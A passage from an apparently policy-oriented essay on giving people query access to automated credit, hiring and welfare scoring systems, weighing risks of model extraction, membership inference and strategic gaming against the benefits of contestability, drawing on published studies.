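How much the applicant learns depends on how the lender measures "nearest". Straight-line distance reveals the rule. If the lender instead adds up the sizes of the changes, the nearest file changes only the fact with the largest weight, so the applicant would hear that she needs 11 years in her job. She would learn that a year counts for at least as much as a unit of income, but not how much income counts. Otto and colleagues show that with this kind of distance, a copier typically needs one more explanation than there are facts.

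They also consider robust counterfactuals, which still lead to acceptance if the person's details turn out slightly different. These roughly double the number of queries needed to copy a rule when distance is measured as the sum of the changes. The table compares what it takes to copy a rule based on a weighted sum of 12 facts.

| What each answer contains | Queries needed | What the copier gets |
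|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 13 | The exact score for any file |
| Accept or refuse | About 120 | The boundary, to roughly one part in a thousand |
| Nearest counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 | The exact boundary |
| Nearest counterfactual, sum of changes | 13 | The exact boundary |
| Robust counterfactual, sum of changes | 13, plus 13 accept-or-refuse queries | The exact boundary |

The proofs assume that the owner returns the exact nearest point and that every fact can take any value. A lender that rounds 7.4 years to eight, or suggests only changes an applicant could make, does not meet these assumptions. But the simple case of a linear model still matters. Otto and colleagues point out that banking rules favour linear models because people can understand them.

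For decision trees, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an attack that also produces an exact copy. The attacker requests the nearest counterfactual to a point in the middle of all possible files, which reveals a value at which the tree divides cases. The attacker then divides the possible files at that value and repeats the query within each part until each part has only one outcome. On models trained on credit, income and criminal justice data, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the method Tramèr and colleagues had used for trees.

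By Khouna and colleagues' formula, the attack could still take 2,047 queries in the worst case for a tree that splits each of five facts at three values. It also requires the model's owner to limit its search for counterfactuals to a region the attacker names. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUTPURSE* that real services rarely offer this. A refused applicant who receives a single letter cannot ask for it.

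Attacks that train an approximate copy are less demanding. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) was the first study of this kind. Oksuz and colleagues report that its attack reached about 93 per cent fidelity on census income data with 1,000 queries. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) reduced the number of queries needed by also asking for the counterfactual of each counterfactual, which gave a pair of points close to the boundary on opposite sides.

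Aïvodji and colleagues also found that a model is easier to copy when its owner offers several different explanations for each case. Barocas and colleagues had suggested this practice to give applicants better starting points, so it helps both applicants and people trying to copy the model.

Not every explanation adds to the risk. Magara and colleagues analyzed a published attack that uses explanations to choose its next query, testing it on six datasets and five types of model. A ranking of the most influential facts gave the attacker no consistent advantage. One explanation tool, LIME, also divides each numerical fact into intervals, and knowing where the intervals begin raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. But by default LIME derives these starting points from the distribution of ordinary data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. An attack based on this requested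 no explanations and still achieved 7 percentage points more fidelity on numerical facts than the published attack, which used them.

The attackers in that study received probabilities, had some realistic data and knew what type of model they were copying. Under those conditions, withholding LIME's intervals does very little to prevent copying. The nearest counterfactual would help an attacker more, because it gives them a point on the boundary that they would otherwise have to search for.

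A lender might refuse to answer 50 queries for fear that someone will copy its model. If it also sends every rejected applicant an exact nearest counterfactual, meaning the smallest change that would have led to approval, those letters may disclose more about the model than answering the queries would.

### Who loses when someone copies a model?

SCHUFA publishes the formula for its new score, and Canada publishes the one for its immigration points, so nobody can steal either. Both judged that they could operate with a formula everyone knows. This weakens any general claim that scoring depends on secrecy, though it does not show that every lender could do the same.

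A company that keeps its scorecard private may have spent a great deal on data, staff and testing. A rival could avoid some of that cost by copying the scorecard. But its customers may repay differently, so it would still have to check the copy against its own records and choose its own cut-off. It would also have to update the copy when the economy changed. Many different models often predict about equally well, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, so a rival with good repayment data could train its own. A copy is worth more to a newcomer without data.

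Two kinds of owner have more to lose. A vendor whose only product is the model could lose sales if someone copied it, and applicants to any one of its customers might be able to do so. The owner of a fraud detector faces a security problem, because someone with a copy can test any number of transactions without the owner having a record of the attempts. A court balancing a trade secret against an applicant's rights could reasonably ask which of these losses the company faces.

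A copy of the model can also help the people it judges. Finding a gap of two percentage points between groups can take more than 1,000 pairs of files, far more than each person's 50 queries allow. Applicants with an exact copy of a scorecard could check it against a few fresh answers from the owner, then run those pairs on a laptop. An approximate copy would be much less reliable. If it disagrees with the original in 7 per cent of cases, its errors could easily create or hide a two-point gap.

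This kind of copying is very different from mass distillation, in which a developer trains a new language model on a very large number of another model's outputs to reproduce its general abilities. An employer's test interface would return a score for each altered CV, and fifty scores, or even 5,000, would not teach a new model to write or program. They might reveal how the employer's system ranks certain applicants, but the developer of the underlying language model would lose almost nothing.

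### Finding out who was in the training data

Queries can also expose people who never used the interface. In membership inference, someone uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. They usually need to have the record already, and they learn only whether it was used to train the model. That can be harmless if a bank trained the model on all its customers. But if the bank used only customers who had fallen behind on their loans, finding that someone's record was included would reveal that they had fallen behind.

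The attack works because training tends to move the boundary between acceptance and refusal away from the training records, which makes the model more certain about them. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, looked for signs of this certainty in explanations that give each fact a number for its influence on the result. The numbers are all close to zero when the model is certain, because small changes to the file hardly affect the result, but some are large when it is uncertain. A record whose numbers vary little is therefore more likely to have been in the training data.

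Their clearest results came from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each fact would move the output. An owner who offers no explanations still faces this risk if the interface returns precise scores. With 12 numerical facts, a tester can estimate the gradient in 13 queries by submitting the original facts and then changing each one slightly, one at a time.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) tried to infer from a single answer whether a person's record was in a model's training set. The answer was recourse, which is advice on how a refused person could get accepted. It is usually a counterfactual, a changed version of the person's file that the model would accept. They measured the distance between the file and the counterfactual, and treated a long distance as a sign that the person was in the training set. In a stronger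 version, the attacker trains many substitute models on similar data without the person's record, to estimate the distance to expect if she was not in the training set.

The attack's success varied widely. Oksuz and colleagues report that in the worst credit example, it correctly identified 5.13 per cent of members and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of non-members. If an attacker checked 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack would flag about 51 and 10 of them respectively, so about five out of six flags would be right. If only one person in 100 on the attacker's list was a member, about 95 per cent of the flags would be wrong. On several other combinations of data and method, the attack did little better than guessing.

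Later work has not settled how serious the risk is. In *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026), adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy on recordings of brain activity from about 58 to 77 per cent. *XposedMIA* (2026) points out that some methods of generating counterfactuals put members closer to the boundary instead of farther from it, so an attacker who does not know which method was used might draw the wrong conclusion.

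The attacks by Pawelczyk and colleagues were more successful when the model fit its training data too closely and when the data included many facts about each person. In tests on synthetic data with few facts per record, Shokri and colleagues found no link between their signal and whether a record was in the training data. A scorecard with 12 criteria, based on thousands of customers, should therefore reveal little about any one of them. In general, models that can be copied with 50 queries are the least likely to expose individuals, and large models that are harder to copy may expose more.

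Oksuz and colleagues repeatedly found that unusual records leak more than typical ones. Average leakage can therefore hide the people at greatest risk, so an owner should test unusual records separately before declaring an interface safe.

### Explanations made from real customers

Some systems find a counterfactual by searching for the most similar person they accepted, so the explanation is somebody's actual record. A refused applicant in a small town might read that the lender accepted a 43-year-old vet with four children and a salary of £61,000. If she knows only one vet with four children, she has learned his salary. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) calls this an explanation linkage attack.

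Other explanations cite the training records that most influenced a decision. Shokri and colleagues showed that an attacker could use such explanations to recover almost an entire training set when the data contained many facts about each person. Random queries recovered few records, because the same few peculiar ones influenced most decisions and kept reappearing. The researchers therefore chose queries on which the records they already had would have little influence. Members of minorities were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to influence a model more.

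An owner can choose to publish only details that several customers share. Vo, Le and colleagues (2022) tested this with groups of at least two in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations*. The method protected sensitive facts better in most cases, but many of the altered explanations no longer led to a different decision. A refused applicant who received one might spend a year following advice that would not get her the loan.

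A test interface avoids the problem more simply. The tester invents the altered file and the owner returns only that file's score, so the owner doesn't need to reveal any other customer's record.

### Looking into someone else's file

The interface has to load one real record, the tester's own. An abusive former partner who logged in as the tester could read everything the lender holds about her, and would learn more from that record than from the scores.

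Even a score alone can reveal facts about a person's file. On the example scorecard, nobody with a missed payment can score above 475. A landlord who knows the scorecard's points and sees that a tenant scored 490 can tell that her file shows no missed payment. If she scored 400, he can be fairly sure that it shows one, because otherwise she would need at least 12 credit enquiries to score so low.

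Detailed explanations reveal more. Many use Shapley values, which divide a score among the facts that produced it. In a simple weighted sum, each fact's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose the score rises by two points for every £1,000 of income, and average income is £30,000. If a woman's report shows that income added 20 points, her income must be £40,000.

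Oksuz and colleagues describe attackers who did not know the model's weights beforehand. The attackers sent their own records to commercial services, learned how inputs related to explanations, and then estimated another person's private data from that person's report. The person did not have to be in the training data. In a separate study, researchers could infer race or sex from explanations even when the model had never received it, because other facts served as proxies.

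A limit on queries does not stop this, because the attacker can learn the pattern from queries about himself and then needs only a leaked copy of her report. Owners should treat the reports as sensitive records, restrict who can open them and delete them when nobody needs them. Applicants should show a landlord only the result he asked for and keep the breakdown private, though they may not always have the choice.

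### What the tester reveals to the firm

Queries also reveal the tester's concerns to the system's owner. A woman who repeatedly removes a three-year career break from her queries shows her employer that she suspects the break counts against her. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, could have tested whether his diagnosis affected his job applications only by disclosing it to the hiring system, and he might have preferred to keep it from employers.

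*What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a cryptographic scheme that lets a person retrieve the file closest to her own from a database of accepted ones, without the institution learning anything about her details. One version also hides which facts she is unwilling to change. But she sees the accepted file she retrieves, and the versions differ in how much of the rest of the database they protect. If the files belong to real customers, the scheme protects her privacy but reveals information about them. Because it only looks up existing files, she could not use it to run an altered file of her choice through the model.

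A legal restriction would be easier to introduce. A rule could forbid the owner to use a person's queries in later decisions about her, and the owner could let only the staff who run the interface see individual queries. Deleting the queries immediately would protect her best, but an inspector needs them to check that the owner answered honestly. Encrypting each log and opening it only in a dispute would be a reasonable compromise.

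### What protection costs an honest tester

The simplest protection is to make the answers less precise. If the example lender rounded its scores to the nearest 50, a copier could no longer read off the points, but the borrower would lose information too. She would score 445 with five years at her address and 430 with no enquiries on her file, but both would appear as 450. Rounding to the nearest five would preserve the difference but would not slow a copier, because every value on that scorecard is a multiple of five.

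Rounding can also remove grounds for appeal. In Stewart's scheme, a fall from the 54th to the 48th percentile is grounds for appeal if the cut-off is the 60th, but rounding to the nearest ten hides the fall because both rankings become 50. Someone copying the model can still search for the boundary using only "accept" or "refuse" answers, which takes about 120 queries. Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded in 2016 that returning only the outcome makes copying less effective but still potentially harmful.

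Random noise has a comparable effect, and hurts individuals more than groups. If each score varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, a group can repeat a query 25 times and average the answers, which reduces the standard deviation of the result to 1 point. One person would use half her query budget to do the same for that one score. The owner could return the same noisy answer every time, but then the borrower could never find out that it was wrong.

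Noise also has to be added to the right outputs. Oksuz and colleagues describe a defence that disguised a model's confidence scores but left its explanations untouched, and membership attacks that used the explanations still worked well. Another defence slightly altered explanations of images, which changed the success of copying by less than one percentage point. In a third study, limiting and blurring explanations cut membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent and made the explanations at most 3.3 per cent less useful on average. These methods are therefore worth testing on the particular system before anyone relies on them.

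Identity checks are more clearly worthwhile. They keep strangers out of a person's file and stop someone who wants to copy the model from opening 20 accounts. The owner could tie each query budget to the reference number of a real decision, so that anyone who wanted another 50 queries would have to apply again. The checks are harder for people without standard documents, who may already have trouble getting credit, so an interface should offer them another way to prove who they are. Identity checks also can't stop three genuine applicants from working together.

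To catch cooperation, the owner would have to compare queries from different people. Some detectors look for unusual patterns, but Oksuz and colleagues note that an attack with few queries can resemble ordinary use, and that attackers can spread it across several identities. On a test interface, the two would look almost identical, because changing one fact at a time is both the most efficient way to copy a weighted sum and what any sensible applicant would do. Three women who compare notes about career breaks would look just like three people copying the scorecard.

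An owner who suspended accounts on this evidence could cut people off just as they found something suspicious. It would be fairer to require an outside review before any suspension and to let groups register joint investigations in advance. For a simple score, the owner might do better to accept that determined people can copy it than to pay for detection.

Differential privacy gives a firmer guarantee about the people in the training data. It adds calibrated randomness during training, so that including or leaving out any one person's record changes the probability of any given result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. The owner chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. In the strictest form, with ε set to 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members can correctly flag at most 2.7 per cent of members, compared with 5.13 per cent in the credit example. The guarantee covers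 anything anyone calculates from the finished model, so it holds no matter how many queries people pool.

Differential privacy does not prevent copying, because a private model is as easy to copy as any other. It also does not protect the file a tester submits, which was not part of the training data. The randomness can also make the model less accurate and shift its decision boundary, making the advice applicants receive less useful. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe a trade-off among leakage, accuracy and the quality of explanations.

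The owner would also have to use the private model for real decisions. If it protected only the version behind the test interface, the tester would be querying a different model from the one that refused her. Any loss of accuracy would therefore affect every applicant.

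## Would people use what they learn to game the decision?

Differential privacy protects the people in the training data, but it doesn't limit what an applicant does with the answers she gets. When she learns which fact led to her loan being denied, she may correct it if it is wrong, as the borrower with the disputed missed payment wants to do. She may become a safer borrower, for instance by paying off debts. Or she may game the system by changing what it measures without changing what it is meant to predict.

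A correction makes the decision more accurate, and an improvement gives the lender a better customer. Gaming usually does neither, but there are exceptions. The tutor applicant resubmitted her details with a later birth date, but her age did not affect how well she could teach. If the software rejected people for their age, as the EEOC alleged, the false date only undid a bad decision.

### What a change costs

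People can game a decision without lying. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly on the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads without breaking any rule, but this wouldn't help the child learn.

In their model, the owner first announces a rule for accepting people. Each person then decides whether to change the facts that the rule uses. She does so only if the change gets her accepted and costs less than acceptance is worth to her. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) writes this last condition as

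*c*(*x*, *x̂*) < *u*

where *x* stands for her original facts, *x̂* for the altered ones, *c* for the cost of the change and *u* for the value of acceptance. An owner who foresees these changes should choose the rule that will be most accurate after people have made them, which may not be the rule that best fits the old data.

Suppose a lender gives 5 points for each of the last 12 months in which an applicant paid every bill on time, and 20 points for having a savings account. It accepts anyone with at least 60 points. The lender counts the account because people who had one repaid more often in the past. Opening an account costs £10. One applicant is short of money, so each further month of on-time payment would cost her £200. The loan is worth £300 to her. Anyone with at least ten on-time months is a good risk.

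| Applicant | Rule secret, cut-off 60 | Rule public, cut-off 60 | Rule public, cut-off 70 | Account ignored, cut-off 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: 10 months, has an account | 70, accepted | 70, accepted | 70, accepted | 50, accepted |
| Beth: 10 months, no account | 50, refused | 70, accepted | 70, accepted | 50, accepted |
| Cara: 8 months, no account | 40, refused | 60, accepted | 40, refused | 40, refused |

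When the rule becomes public, Beth and Cara both open an account. The lender now accepts Beth, whom it used to refuse by mistake, but it also accepts Cara, who is a bad risk. Raising the cut-off to 70 keeps Cara out, because she would need two more on-time months as well as the account, and the £410 cost is more than the loan is worth to her.

Beth still has to open an account she doesn't need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines "social burden" as the average cost that a rule imposes on qualified people who want to be accepted. If the lender ignored the account, Beth wouldn't have to open one, but the lender would lose whatever the account revealed about people who opened one for other reasons.

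The lender in this example knows all the costs, but real owners have to estimate them. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, such as a price for each extra book. They also proved that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) adds that an owner may be able to learn a type of rule from ordinary data but not from data on people who change their behavior in response to the rule, even when their costs are very simple. So good design can reduce gaming but won't always eliminate it.

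### Rules that reward real effort

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when a rule can lead people to put in the kind of effort its owner wants, whereas much of the research on gaming treats every response to a rule as harmful.

Suppose a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 marks to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 marks to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If the two count equally, an hour of studying raises the grade by 2 marks and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by only 1.5, so a student who wants the best grade will study.

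To match an hour of study, the student would have to cheat for 40 minutes and copy for another 40. If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, she could match it in 48 minutes total, and no weighting of the two marks would make her study.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any rule that never penalises higher marks can encourage the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. A scorecard is a weighted sum, so a lender doesn't need a more complicated formula to encourage good behaviour. It does need to count facts that change together when a borrower really improves. For example, paying off a credit card lowers a borrower's debts and makes her less likely to miss a payment, while opening an unnecessary account does neither.

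The model assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops the first assumption and considers people who may not fully understand the rule or how the facts affect one another. Someone with 50 queries is closer to this situation.

A rule can also encourage harmful behaviour that is neither gaming nor improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's example of a child welfare tool that counts a family's past use of public services, such as food stamps, towards its risk score. Parents who learn this may stop asking for help they need.

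### Colombia's poverty score

Starting in 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed households in poorer areas about their housing, utilities, schooling, income and family. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Sometime after July 1997, the central government gave local officials the formula.

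Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the scores of about 18 million people. From 1998, the number of people dropped sharply at scores just above 47. Camacho and Conover found no such drop when they applied the scoring formula to national household surveys, which did not determine anyone's benefits.

Much of their evidence points to officials rather than families. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. Their recorded answers about schooling, earnings and possessions were identical, and all of them scored 31. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97 per cent of them below the cut-off. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits their theory that politicians exchanged low scores for votes. By their rough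 estimate, about three million people had altered scores, at a cost of 7 per cent of the health and social security budget.

The formula's release was probably not the only cause. At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify them, and local politicians held more interviews around elections. As people learned they needed a low score, politicians had more reason to give them one.

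Secrecy did not end the manipulation either. In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire and kept its formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that found individuals manipulating this second census. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) also found many households just on the eligible side of a benefit threshold in the country of Georgia, and attribute the manipulation to the households themselves.

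### Televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia's government also uses a census of household possessions to decide who gets benefits. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested whether its questions changed what people bought. In 2015 the census reached 25 million households across 34 provinces. In each province it included a question about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and another about either mobile phone SIM cards or toilets, with each question chosen at random.

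Six months later, a separate survey found that households in the provinces where the television question was asked were 15 per cent less likely to report owning a flat-screen set. Shop sales showed no corresponding fall, and the researchers estimate that at least 96 per cent of the drop was in what people reported rather than in what they owned. A year later the difference had disappeared. The question about SIM cards had no detectable effect on how many cards people reported or actually had.

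This is good evidence that people did not give up televisions in the hope of benefits. It is much weaker evidence about query access, because the government kept the formula secret. Households knew which questions the government asked, but not how much a television counted among 34 kinds of possessions and housing features. The researchers also mention a simpler measure of wealth that did change behaviour. The window tax in England and Scotland led people to board up their windows.

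### A formula and a calculator in Kenya

The Kenyan experiment came much closer to a test interface. Some lenders in Kenya score people by how they use their phones. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitated these lenders, and they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners. Financial rules kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash instead. In some weeks, for example, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income.

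The researchers first paid people to change their habits, for instance 3 shillings for every text they sent, and measured how easily each habit changed. Participants found it easier to change their outgoing messages than their incoming ones, and their texts than their calls. The researchers then built a "strategy-robust" rule that gave less weight to habits people could easily change. It gave outgoing texts almost three quarters less weight than the ordinary rule for guessing income did, and it ignored the total number of incoming texts.

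They randomly assigned participants to one of the two rules and either kept the rule secret or revealed its weights. Participants who saw the weights also got a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different phone use. The table gives each rule's typical error in dollars, averaged over tests of predicting income, intelligence and phone activity.

| Rule | Secret | Revealed, with a calculator |
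|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Revealing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23 per cent. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that transparency increases error by no more than 8 per cent, because they compare the revealed robust rule, which had an error of $4.31, with the secret ordinary rule, which had an error of $4.00. But for an owner who would use the robust rule anyway, revealing it increases the error from $3.80 to $4.31, or 13 per cent.

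These four figures are imprecise because each is based on only 216 to 252 weekly results. Phone use also predicted income poorly from the start, explaining about 2 per cent of the differences between people, so a lender with better data might lose more accuracy or less.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What people knew | Who could alter the data | How hard it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camacho and Conover | Officials had the whole formula | Officials, and families to some extent | Easy where nobody watched the officials |
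| Banerjee and colleagues | The questions, but not the formula | Households | Easy to deny owning a television, costly to go without one |
| Björkegren and colleagues | Some saw the whole formula and a calculator | The phone's owner | Cheap for texts, dearer for calls |

In Colombia, the officials who learned the formula also controlled the records and gained votes by altering them. A test interface would not give borrowers control of their records. If a borrower removed a missed payment from her test file, her real file would stay the same, and only the creditor or the credit agency could change it. A loan broker or branch employee who runs queries and enters applicants' details would be more like the Colombian officials.

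Independent records also help expose false answers. Shop sales exposed the false answers about televisions, and a lender can often check a stated salary against an employer's or a bank's records. The Colombian data suggest another safeguard, checking for a sudden cluster of applicants just above the cut-off after the interface opens. Honest improvement could also produce a cluster, so it would not prove gaming on its own, but it would be more suspicious if it came mainly from facts that applicants supply themselves.

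### CVs written for an AI screener

Job applicants write their own CVs, so they can act on a query's result within minutes. Maria, the engineer in Stewart's example, scored higher when she replaced two older technologies with newer ones in a query. Making the same change to her real CV would be a lie unless she knows the newer technologies, in which case it would be a useful correction.

Her other change of wording, from "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack", is harder to classify. It may describe the same work in terms the model scores higher. An applicant who finds such a phrase gains an advantage over equally good engineers who don't, and language models have made it very easy to produce many versions of a CV. Wording is like the savings account in the earlier example, and years of experience are like the on-time payments.

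If every applicant used the preferred phrase, the employer couldn't use it to tell them apart. The employer could then stop scoring style and rely more on work samples or confirmed experience, which are harder to fake. That change would help even without a test interface, since applicants can already ask a public language model to rate their CVs. A test interface would make that feedback more reliable. A trial like the one in Kenya, with some applicants seeing their scores and others not, could measure how much accuracy the employer would lose.

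### Are credit signals too costly to fake?

Citron and Pasquale think that the evidence for gaming is too weak to justify keeping credit scores secret. They argue that a good credit history is much harder to fake than a high ranking in web search, where someone can push a site up by setting up many linked pages. This is convincing for the largest items on many scorecards, such as repayment history, because the surest way to improve them is to repay loans.

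Citron and Pasquale concede that incidental signs of good credit would lose much of their value if everyone knew about them. If people learned that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, those most desperate for a loan might be the most likely to open or close accounts to reach it, and having four accounts could then become a sign of bad credit. They also cite a critic who warned in 2012 that if public formulas made shared scores less useful, more banks would build private scores that consumers could not see.

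Their answer is to let scorers keep their formulas from the public only if they show that publicity does harm. Regulators and outside experts would still get access. The Kenyan study offers a way to produce such evidence in advance. Its researchers could estimate the loss from publishing a rule without revealing it, based on how hard each habit was to change. They predicted an average loss of at most 4 per cent, half of what they then measured, so an owner should treat such estimates as rough.

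### Testers who want the loan

A limit on queries that protects a complex model from copying may do little to prevent gaming. Stewart argues that 50 queries would cover less than 1 per cent of the possible inputs to a typical system, too few to map its decisions. But an applicant can game a decision by finding one change that would alter it. Cara needed one query to find out that a savings account would get her the loan.

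Stewart also points out that fair-housing testing has gone on in the United States since 1968 without the wave of gaming that critics might have predicted, but offers no data. A more basic weakness of the comparison is that housing testers are gathering evidence rather than looking for a home. A tester who learns that a landlord prefers white tenants can report it, but she has no application of her own to improve, whereas a refused borrower wants the loan and will probably apply again.

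Legitimate applicants can have a reason to game the decision. Beth was a good risk, but the rule refused her anyway, and opening an unnecessary account was the easiest way to get accepted. Her case shows why Stewart is wrong to reply that legitimate applicants have no reason to game because their real qualifications are what matter.

The analogy works better for queries about race, sex or age. These resemble a housing test, and an applicant can do little to exploit the answers because she cannot change those traits. She might hide them, for instance by leaving her graduation year off her CV, but an employer has no good reason to object to that. The risk comes mainly from queries about facts that are easy to change and hard to check, so an owner worried about gaming could restrict those queries and still answer the rest.

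### Fraud detection

Fraud detectors are the hardest case. A thief with a stolen card can easily change the size or timing of a payment, gains from every payment that gets through, and can try again with another card. He also needs the bank to mistake him for the cardholder, unlike a wrongly refused borrower, who wants the lender to judge her accurately.

Some signals are still hard for a fraudster to change. A spammer who removes a link to harmful software from a message escapes one filter but defeats the purpose of sending it. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It outperformed a standard method even when they had misjudged how hard the signals were to change and only a little gaming took place. But fraudsters who know which signals a bank relies on can look for a scheme that doesn't produce them.

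Letting people directly query how a live detector treats payments would therefore be unwise, and Stewart's proposal for mediated access is more sensible. Stewart also suggests delaying access, which works for a single blocked payment, but if the bank uses the same detector a month later, an answer about that payment can still help someone game it.

A system should not be exempt from query access just because it is labelled as fraud detection. Telling a woman on welfare in Rotterdam how the city's model would have scored her if she were a man would not help her hide undeclared income. The city could have answered such questions while withholding any signals that a cheat could easily alter.

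### Who does secrecy favour?

Some people will learn a rule even if it is kept secret. Hardt and colleagues note that information leaks and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy creates inequality between insiders who know how the system works and everyone else. A former employee can advise paying clients, and a broker who handles hundreds of applications can see which ones succeed, but someone who applies for one mortgage in ten years learns almost nothing from the result.

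Free advice on gaming decisions is plentiful but unreliable. Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites with the phrase "hack your credit score". In their experiment, people who tried to look like high earners without seeing the rule tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the rule tended to change their behavior in the right direction, but both patterns were too noisy to be certain.

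Opening the rule to everyone would reduce the advantage of paid advice but not remove it. In Kenya, the people who were best at changing their phone habits found it about 2.5 times as easy as those who were worst at it. A poor applicant may also need a year to pay off a credit card balance that a rich one could pay off the day she learns it matters. If only refused applicants can query the system, some of them may sell what they learn.

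Owners who keep their models secret often retrain them when people adapt. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, retraining sometimes worked badly and never settled on a stable rule. After retraining, last year's advice may also no longer help an honest applicant who follows it, while a client of a well-informed adviser hears about the change first.

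## Who should hold the access, and who can make use of it?

A paid adviser who works out how a lender's secret model behaves can sell that knowledge. Lawmakers who want to open the model to queries must decide who else may use it, such as the people it judges, advocates or unions acting for them, journalists and researchers, or a regulator and the auditors it appoints.

| Holder | Can detect | Lacks | Main risk |
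|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subject | A fact that changed her own result | Other people's results, and often time or expertise | She games the decision |
| Advocate or union | The same odd result in several members' cases | Files of people the system accepted | It sells what it learns, or puts the group's interests before the member's |
| Journalist or researcher | Group differences that nobody has complained about | Real files and the owner's cooperation | Personal data leak, or a mistaken result gets wide publicity |
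| Regulator or appointed auditor | Patterns across all applicants, and a switched model | Staff, and knowledge of individual lives | It does nothing, or grows too close to the owner |

The borrower who disputes a missed payment may know that she paid, but nobody could learn that from the lender's records. Her entry looks like any other missed payment to a regulator with 100,000 files. But the regulator, unlike her, can compare refused applicants with accepted ones.

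If six union members were not promoted after parental leave, each might blame bad luck until the union helped them compare their queries. But members who were promoted would have less reason to come forward, so the union still could not work out how often leave makes a difference.

Outsiders with technical skill may not know where to look. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) notes that expert audits often miss serious problems that ordinary users notice quickly. The experts may lack the relevant cultural knowledge, or the problem may appear only in uses they did not expect. This evidence comes from cases in which users found something, so it does not show how often they look and find nothing.

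### Can untrained people learn from queries?

Many people already try to understand automated systems by changing what they enter. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) reports interviews with ten people who knew services such as online credit card approval but were not required to have expertise in algorithms. Eight described changing the values to see how the result changed. Eight had also wondered why friends got a different decision from theirs, which they could not fully explain by querying only their own files.

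In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues measured how much people learn this way. They recruited 199 American adults online and showed them an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. The algorithm used fifteen facts about each applicant, such as test scores and grades.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. People with an interactive version could change an applicant's facts and see the new decision, while those with a static version could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Half of these four versions also included a chart showing how the facts added up to the decision. The fifth version, for a control group, showed only a list of the facts. Everyone then answered 12 questions, such as which of two improvements would help an applicant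 more.

| Version | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants and chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Changeable applicants | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Changeable applicants and chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

The version that let people change the applicants but showed no chart is the closest to a test interface. People who used it got about two more answers right than the control group, but they took twice as long and still missed about five of the 12 questions. The chart helped less than the ability to change the applicants. People with a degree scored higher overall, but Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the interactive versions helped them more than others.

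None of the versions changed how much people trusted the algorithm. Some participants disliked having a machine make such a decision, however well they understood the algorithm. An owner should therefore not expect a test interface to win over the people the system refuses.

The experiment gives only indirect evidence about contesting a decision. The algorithm had not judged any of the participants, and the questions tested whether they could predict its behaviour, not whether they could spot its mistakes. A borrower who has been refused a loan has a stronger motive to persist than the participants had, knows her own file, and needs to understand only the part of the model that affected her.

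### Seventeen amateur auditors

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) gave non-experts the harder job of finding general faults in a system. They asked 17 people without technical training to audit Perspective API, a widely used program that scores online comments for toxicity. An audit like this normally requires someone to label thousands of comments, so the researchers built a tool, IndieLabel, to reduce the work.

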